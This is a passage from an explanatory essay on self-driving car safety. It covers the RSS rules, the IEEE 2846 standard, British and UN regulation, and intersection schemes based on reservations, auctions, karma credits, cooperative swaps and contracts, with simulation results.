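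On the narrow street in Austin where a Waymo met a Zoox, RSS would have required both cars to brake, and the car on the wrong side of the road to brake harder. Its five rules don't determine which car should then reverse. A central system could assign the order in which cars pass before they arrive, but RSS doesn't include one.

### How much caution is too much

Under RSS, a car may move in front of another if the car behind has room to brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rejected the idea that a car should never make anyone else slow down, because it would then never change lanes in heavy traffic. They knew that an overcautious car would confuse drivers and block traffic.

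Even so, the rule can be strict. In the merge discussed earlier, driver B was 8 metres behind car A, and both were travelling at 15 metres per second. Under the same assumptions as in the 40.4-metre example, the required gap at that speed is 25.7 metres. A could signal and drift towards the line, but it would have to wait for B to drop back before crossing. Waiting protects A from misjudging B, but it may leave A stuck at the end of its lane.

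Mobileye's *Vision Zero* (2019) argues that RSS can eliminate accidents caused by bad decisions without reducing the flow of traffic. The effect on flow depends on how large a gap RSS requires between cars. If cars are 5 metres long and travel at 20 metres per second, a lane carries about 1,590 of them an hour with gaps of 40.4 metres, and about 4,040 with gaps of 12.8 metres.

*Vision Zero* also proposes a version for human drivers, in which the car automatically brakes gently to keep a safe distance. Drivers who want to drive competitively could switch it off and accept a higher risk of an accident. The off switch has the same weakness as a personal ethics setting, because people outside the car share the risk.

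Other researchers have tried to make the rules less restrictive. The survey *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) says the rules can reduce comfort, progress and fuel efficiency. It suggests adapting them to local traffic, taking turn signals into account, and letting cars swerve as well as brake, which would shorten the required distances.

*SafeCast* (2025), a method for predicting traffic, estimates braking and acceleration limits from how nearby vehicles have been moving. These estimates should fit ordinary traffic better than one set of worst-case limits for every vehicle. But past driving is an unreliable guide to the most important limit, how hard a driver might brake in an emergency. A driver who has braked gently so far may still brake hard when a child runs into the road.

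*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) recommends tuning the rules' parameters to what people expect where the car drives. Those expectations are a reasonable guide to politeness, but they are less reliable for safety in a city where tailgating is common.

### From RSS to an industry standard

Koopman and colleagues report that Mobileye's test fleet of driverless cars was using RSS by 2019. In April 2022, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published IEEE 2846-2022, an industry standard based on a related idea. Intel's Jack Weast, one of Koopman's co-authors, chaired the standard's working group for more than two years. Francesca Favaro of Waymo became acting chair when he stepped down, so more than one company helped lead the work.

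According to IEEE (2022), the IEEE 2846 standard sets out, for a range of scenarios, the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that a safety model must consider. For example, a model for following another car might have to allow for the car in front braking hard. A company can meet the standard with RSS or another model.

The standard stops a company from leaving out an inconvenient kind of behaviour, but the company still chooses how hard to assume the car in front might brake, and it can choose a value that suits its own interests. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives methods for finding and checking such values. IEEE says that the standard doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction, and that following it doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system. The standard remains active and has an amendment, 2846a-2025.

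Researchers still use RSS. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) uses it to classify traffic situations as safe or dangerous.

### The careful and competent driver in British law

British law uses a human driver as its benchmark instead of a formula. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which became law on 20 May 2024, requires the government to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and the roads safer overall than without them. The transport secretary must pay particular regard to the principles when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely.

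The government published a draft on 17 June 2026, in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). Of its ten principles, these bear most directly on how a car treats others:

- **Predictability (principle 5).** The car should behave in ways that others understand and signal its intentions clearly.
- **Safety for all (principle 6).** It should seek to minimise risk to its occupants and other road users, and avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group.
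- **Interaction (principles 7 and 8).** It should interact safely with all road users, particularly the most vulnerable, and respond safely to instructions from the emergency services.

Principle 6 comes close to forbidding a company from protecting its passengers by shifting risk onto others. It could also apply to a company that lets its cars follow more closely by assuming excellent brakes. But the draft gives no distances or braking rates and doesn't define "disproportionate", so regulators would have to decide how large a shift in risk is too large.

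In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* (Clinch and Chamberlayne), the law firm Stewarts argues that cars should have to take active steps to minimise risk instead of merely seeking to. It also argues that the phrase "be considerate around" vulnerable people sounds weaker than the standard of a careful and competent driver. The first change might make little difference until someone defines which steps are sufficient.

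The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had earlier proposed three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who doesn't cause accidents through their own fault, and anything safer than the average driver. The second is very close to RSS's guarantee. The government chose the first, which seems more demanding in one respect, since a careful driver also leaves room for other people's mistakes. RSS allows for those mistakes only within its assumptions about what is reasonable.

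"Careful and competent" is vague, as some members of the public said in government workshops. For cars that keep themselves in lane, the Dutch vehicle authority has a more concrete standard in mind, a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner. The British government rejected a numerical crash target for now, because small trials wouldn't produce enough data to test one. It also decided against a standard higher than the careful and competent driver, because it expected that to delay the cars. One respondent said very cautious cars might provoke more aggressive human driving, much as Millard-Ball predicts for pedestrians.

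The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The principles were still a draft in mid-October. *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, a statement by the technology trade body techUK, says that the transport department still had to analyse the responses and that Parliament must approve the final version. The government expects the full regulatory system by late 2027, according to a summary of the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026).

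### The UN regulation

A United Nations forum that sets common vehicle rules adopted a regulation on automated driving systems, which will be UN Regulation 185, at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026. The regulation, as quoted in the British consultation, requires a system to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must show through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads that their systems are soundly designed and comply with traffic rules. They also need a safety management system and a structured, evidence-based argument that the car is free from unreasonable risk.

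A company could offer a proof based on RSS as part of that evidence, but it would still have to show that its sensors and brakes meet the proof's assumptions and that the car behaves acceptably when other people break the rules.

As of late 2026, the regulation is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect about a month after the June session, but the formal notice (United Nations, 2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries in the underlying treaty six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027.

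## Intersections that allot the right of way by reservation, auction or credits

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) can keep two cars from colliding at a crossing where neither has priority, but it makes both brake and doesn't determine which goes next. A computer at the junction could set the order before they arrive. Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, designed such a system and tested it in simulation. They expected self-driving cars to act in their own interest, so they required the system to work even if every car acts only to arrive sooner.

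### How a car reserves its way across

The computer, or intersection manager, divides the junction into a grid of tiles and keeps a timetable for each one. A car crosses in five steps:

1. On its way to the junction, the car sends a request with its expected arrival time and speed, its size, how hard it can accelerate and brake, and where it wants to go.
2. The manager simulates the car's path moment by moment and works out which tiles it would occupy, with some margin for error.
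3. The manager tries a crossing in which the car speeds up as it enters, and then one at constant speed. If another car already holds a tile at the same moment in both versions, the manager refuses the request.
4. Otherwise, the manager reserves the tiles and sends a confirmation that specifies when to enter, how to accelerate and which lane to leave by.
5. A refused car slows down and asks again. It may not enter without a reservation.

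If two cars request the same tile for the same moment, the one that requested it first gets it. A lost message can delay a car but not cause a crash, because a car assumes it has no reservation until it receives a confirmation. A reservation serves the same purpose as the right-of-way rule in the two-car game, so even a selfish car has reason to obey it.

The grid lets several cars cross at once if their paths don't conflict. The simplest reservation system listed in the survey *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management* (2020) allows only one vehicle in the junction at a time.

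### Delays with and without human drivers

In a test with one lane in each direction, Dresner and Stone increased the traffic beyond the capacity of every traffic light they tried. A reservation system with a two-by-two grid still added less than a tenth of a second to the average trip. With three lanes in each direction and some cars turning, the average delay was at most 0.35 seconds. Dresner and Stone say that reservations can reduce delay about a hundredfold.

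An early version could still jam. Cars had to keep a constant speed while crossing, so a car that had slowed down held its tiles for longer. Each slow car made the next one slow down even more, until nothing moved. Letting cars accelerate inside the junction solved the problem.

Human drivers can't send requests, so they follow ordinary traffic lights. The manager keeps free every tile that a driver with a green light might use, and a self-driving car may cross on red if it can reserve the tiles it needs from those that remain. When half the drivers were human, the human drivers waited slightly longer than the self-driving cars, but no longer than they would have at ordinary lights.

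Delays fell sharply only when at most about one driver in ten was human. The lights could then turn green for one lane at a time, which left most of the junction to cars with reservations. But when human drivers made up 5% of the traffic, they waited much longer than the average vehicle, and in light traffic they waited longer than at an ordinary light. Dresner and Stone consider this worthwhile because the other 95% gain so much. A planner with equal regard for everyone might agree, but the people who lose would include those who can't afford a self-driving car.

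### When a car breaks down in the junction

The manager sends cars past one another so closely that they have to ignore near misses that would make them brake on an open road. To find out how serious a failure could be, Dresner and Stone made a car stop suddenly in heavy traffic and counted the crashed vehicles, including the first one, over the next minute. The table gives the averages when all the cars drive themselves.

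| Manager's response | 3 lanes each way | 6 lanes each way |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 90.9 |
| Stops granting reservations | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Also broadcasts a warning, which 60% of cars receive | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Also broadcasts a warning, which all cars receive | 1.4 | 1.8 |

In the last three rows, the manager received news of the crash immediately. When the news arrived 5 seconds late, about as many cars crashed as when no car received the warning.

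Dresner and Stone estimate that their reservation system would reduce collisions at intersections by more than 80%. The figure seems to be based on a report that driver error causes over 95% of accidents. If self-driving cars eliminated those accidents, 5% would remain, and if each involved 3.2 vehicles instead of one, the number of vehicles in accidents would be 16% of today's. But self-driving cars also make errors, as when Waymos drove into closed construction zones. RSS would probably also forbid many of the system's close passes, because the later car couldn't stop in time if the earlier one broke down.

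### What a selfish car would ask for

Serving requests in order of arrival encourages cars to ask early. In early tests, cars further back in a lane booked tiles that the car at the front needed. The front car couldn't move, so the cars behind it couldn't use their bookings. Dresner and Stone's remedy estimates each car's distance from the junction as

arrival speed × time until arrival.

The manager treats a car that expects to arrive in 4 seconds at 20 metres per second as 80 metres away, and a car waiting at the line as 0 metres away. After refusing a car, it refuses requests from cars further back in the same lane until a nearer car has a slot.

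Dresner and Stone argue that cars have no incentive to misreport their arrival time or speed. This is mostly right, since a slot is useless to a car that arrives at the wrong moment. A car also can't hold several slots in the version described in *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014), because a new request cancels its earlier reservation. But booking is free, so a selfish car may book a slot it will probably miss.

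Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car has a 20% chance of arriving in time for an early slot, which would save it 5 seconds. If it books the slot, another car has to wait 3 seconds, whether or not the first car arrives in time. Booking saves the first car 1 second on average and delays the other by 3, so the first car will book if the weight it puts on others' time, w, is below 1/3. Since the car misses the slot 80% of the time, a charge for unused slots worth more than 1.25 seconds would deter even a selfish car.

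A wider problem is that cars can send false messages. A digital signature can show which car sent a message, and the manager can check the car's stated size, speed and arrival time against what its own cameras record, but cameras can't measure how urgent a trip is.

Dresner and Stone let ambulances add an emergency flag to their requests. While an ambulance approaches, the manager grants reservations only to vehicles in its lane, which also clears the cars ahead of it. They warn that ordinary cars could abuse the flag and suggest protecting it with a secret key. That could work for ambulances because a public authority can decide who gets a key, but the authority can't check every passenger's claim to be late for a flight.

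### Paying to go first

An auction makes it costly to claim urgency. *Auction-based autonomous intersection management* (Carlino, Boyles and Stone, 2013) proposes that software in each car bid money or credits on the passenger's behalf. The highest bidder goes first and pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose car B would pay $0.90 to go first and car A would pay $0.40. If both bid those amounts, B wins and pays A's bid of $0.40. B gains nothing by bidding less than $0.90, because its own bid doesn't affect the price and a bid below $0.40 would lose. A gains nothing by exaggerating, because if it bid $1.00, it would win but pay $0.90 for something worth $0.40 to it. In a single auction between two cars, even a selfish car therefore can't do better than bidding what going first is worth to it.

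Now suppose three cars are waiting behind A, and each would pay $0.30 to move up. The four cars in A's lane would together pay $1.30, so their lane should go before B. Carlino and colleagues let the cars behind add their bids to the front car's bid. The winning lane pays the runner-up's total, and its cars split that cost in proportion to their bids.

This improves the order but removes the incentive to be honest. The table shows what happens if some of the cars behind A bid nothing and leave the others to pay.

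| Cars behind A that bid $0.30 | Total for A's lane | Who goes first | What the winners pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.30 | A | A pays $0.28, the others about $0.21 each |
| 2 | $1.00 | A | A pays $0.36, the two bidders $0.27 each |
| 1 | $0.70 | B | B pays $0.70 |
| 0 | $0.40 | B | B pays $0.40 |

One car can save $0.21 by bidding nothing, and its lane still wins the auction. If two cars do this, B goes first and their whole lane waits. Paying for the car in front is also risky because the car that paid has to bid again in the next auction and may lose to new arrivals in other lanes.

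### Trip times in four cities

Carlino and colleagues simulated 30,000 trips in each of four cities and gave each driver a budget between $0 and $5. In their main auction, a car divides its remaining budget equally among the intersections ahead and doesn't pay for cars in front of it. At traffic lights, cars bid for a green phase instead, so several cars can support the same phase.

They also tried "system bids", which multiply the bids of some cars, such as those that have waited a long time, to keep traffic moving. The table gives average trip times in minutes. "Equal bids" means every car's bid counts the same, so the longer queue tends to win.

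| City | First come, first served | Equal bids | Auction | Equal bids with system bids | Auction with system bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 81 | 80 | 77 | 78 | 72 |
| Baton Rouge | 27 | 29 | 30 | 21 | 21 |
| San Francisco | 31 | 31 | 27 | 27 | 26 |
| Seattle | 79 | 49 | 44 | 60 | 58 |

The auction beat first come, first served in three cities but not in Baton Rouge. In Seattle, most of the gain came from giving every car an equal bid, and letting drivers bid different amounts saved only another 5 minutes. System bids helped greatly in Baton Rouge but made things worse in Seattle. Carlino and colleagues set the strength of the system bids by hand and call for more trials. Their simulation also left out strategic bidding, so the results can't show how much harm free-riding would do.

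Levin and Boyles's comparison in *Intersection auctions and reservation-based control in dynamic traffic assignment* suggests that auctions do better than first come, first served because they make the order in which vehicles cross more random. If that is right, a lottery might work about as well without charging anyone.

Auctions also favour people with money. A rich passenger on a shopping trip can outbid a poor one who is late for work. In the simulations, system bids reduced this advantage and nearly eliminated it outside Austin. Carlino and colleagues also suggest giving every driver the same number of credits each week or month to bid instead of money. The credits would belong to drivers rather than cars, so that nobody could get more by buying a second car.

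### Credits earned by yielding

Censi, Bolognani and colleagues (2019), in *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee*, propose credits called karma, which a car earns by letting others go first. When two cars meet, each bids some of its karma. The higher bidder goes first and pays its bid to the other, and a coin toss settles ties. No car can hold more than a fixed maximum, and the total amount of karma never changes.

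For example, suppose car A is late and has 6 points, while car B has 5 and is in no hurry. A bids 4 and B bids 0. A goes first and its 4 points go to B, which leaves A with 2 and B with 9 to spend when it is late. A may never meet B again to return the favour, but karma lets B use the points to bid against other cars.

Karma also gives a selfish car a reason to bid honestly. If it bids high when it isn't in a hurry, it will be short of karma when it is. This works only if the car takes later trips into account. A car that considers only the present bids all its karma whenever it is in a hurry.

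Censi and colleagues simulated 200 cars that were each in a hurry half the time. The penalty for waiting was 3 units for a car in a hurry and zero for any other car. If a coin toss decided which of two cars waited, the average penalty would be 1.5 units per meeting. A central planner with information on which cars were in a hurry would delay one of them only when two met, which happens in a quarter of meetings, so the average would be 0.75 units.

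They then calculated equilibria for selfish cars and varied how much the cars valued the future. When cars valued each later meeting at 85% of the one before, the result was extremely close to the central planner's and spread the delays more evenly. When cars cared only about the present, the result was much worse, though still better than tossing a coin. So in this model, selfish cars that value the future can do nearly as well as cooperative ones. However, all the cars were in a hurry equally often, so the model doesn't cover people who are always in a hurry, who would have few chances to earn karma.

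*A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) extends the theory and examines how payment rules and redistribution could make such a system fairer or more efficient. Redistribution might help people who are often in a hurry, but it would also weaken the reward for yielding.

People seem able to use karma, though not perfectly. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants bid repeatedly for a resource. Ninety percent did better than they would have under random allocation, and most of the others had stopped bidding. The total gain was smaller than the theory predicted for perfectly rational players.

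Robotaxi fleets could bring money back into the system. If a company can pool its cars' karma, its empty cars can earn karma by yielding, and its cars with passengers can spend it. The company could then charge more for faster rides. This might use the road efficiently, but a private owner with one car would struggle to compete. Tying karma to passengers, as Carlino and colleagues suggest for their credits, would limit the fleets' advantage.

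### Swapping places out of consideration

Some cars might give up a slot without payment. In *Sharing is Caring*, Buckman, Pierson and colleagues give cars reservations in order of arrival, then let neighbouring cars in the queue swap. The intersection manager makes a swap only if both cars prefer it, given how much each cares about the other's wait (its social value orientation, or SVO).

If a swap would delay the first car by 1 second and save the second car 3 seconds, the first car agrees when it values the second car's time more than 1/3 as much as its own. A selfish car agrees only to swaps that save it time.

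The table shows average waits in 25 simulations, each with 12 vehicles.

| Cars' SVO | Average wait |
|---|---|
| No swaps | 5.25 s |
| All selfish (0°) | 4.94 s |
| Mixture of 0°, 30° and 45° | 4.43 s |
| All with equal regard (45°) | 4.07 s |

Equal regard reduced the average wait by 22%, compared with 6% for selfish cars. Selfish cars still gained because some swaps make better use of the junction. For example, a car that can't turn left yet because another is in its way may block a third car that could go at once.

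The scheme depends on the manager knowing each car's angle. Buckman and colleagues assume that the manager can observe how considerate a human driver is and that designers choose the angle of a self-driving car. In the mixed group, selfish cars gained more than considerate ones, so a company has an incentive to choose 0°, or to report 0° even if its cars' true angle is different. If every company did this, the average wait would be 4.94 seconds instead of 4.07. A payment would avoid the problem, because if the second car pays the first something worth between 1 and 3 seconds of waiting, both gain from the swap even if they are selfish.

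### Contracts between vehicles

Payments could also settle disputes where there is no manager. In the earlier example from the narrow street in Austin, reversing would delay the Waymo 6 seconds more than waiting for the Zoox to reverse, but would save the Zoox 36 seconds. A selfish Waymo would reverse for any payment worth more than 6 seconds, and a selfish Zoox would offer a payment worth up to 36 seconds. But if such payments became common, a car might block a street on purpose to earn one.

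Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, tested binding agreements of this kind between learning agents. One agent proposes a contract that transfers reward between agents depending on what they do. Any agent can veto it. If all accept, each can still act as it likes, but the payments apply automatically.

In the driving experiment, an ambulance approached a merge behind slower cars. Each moment of delay reduced the ambulance's reward by 100 units and each car's by 1. The ambulance could offer a contract under which each car received a payment if it was behind the ambulance when the ambulance reached the merge, and made a payment if it was still ahead. With two, four and eight vehicles, contracts led to a significantly higher total reward than selfish training alone, and about as high a total as training all the vehicles together to maximise it.

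This is evidence about delay, not collisions, because Christoffersen and colleagues assumed that separate software kept the cars from crashing. The conflict was also easy to solve. If yielding delays a car by 3 moments and saves the ambulance 10, the car loses 3 units and the ambulance gains 1,000. Any w above 0.003 would make the car yield without a contract.

Their theory shows that, with a wide enough choice of contracts, selfish agents reach the best total outcome in every equilibrium. But the agent that proposes the contract can keep the whole gain and leave the others no better off, and the guarantee no longer holds if several agents may propose contracts. In the simulation, payments simply changed each agent's reward, but on a road someone would have to collect them.

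### What each scheme needs on a real road

Researchers have tested all these traffic schemes mainly in simulation. Dresner and Stone say that any deployment would first require extensive tests with real vehicles. None of the studies described here reports a public junction that runs on reservations, auctions, karma, SVO swaps or contracts. *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) still discusses auctions at intersections as a proposal that raises open legal and ethical questions.

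The schemes also differ in how many vehicles must be able to exchange messages.

| Scheme | Connected vehicles needed |
|---|---|
| Reservations alone | All, since human drivers would face a permanent red light |
| Reservations with traffic lights | Any share, but the big gains need about 90% or more |
| Auctions | No known minimum; every simulated car could bid, and an unconnected car could count as bidding zero |
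| Karma | Both cars at each meeting |
| SVO swaps | Any share, but waits grow as the share of human drivers rises |
| Contracts | Every vehicle that the contract covers |

A karma system would start slowly because both cars need accounts to use it. If half of all cars had accounts and cars met at random, both would have one in only a quarter of meetings. If 90% of cars had accounts, both would have one in 81% of meetings.

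Reservations and auctions also need equipment at each junction, although VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone, in *Replacing the Stop Sign*, propose a version for self-driving cars that works without a manager. With or without a manager, rival companies would have to use the same messages. Dresner and Stone list an open standard among their requirements because, without one, each car would need to model the internal workings of every other car it met.
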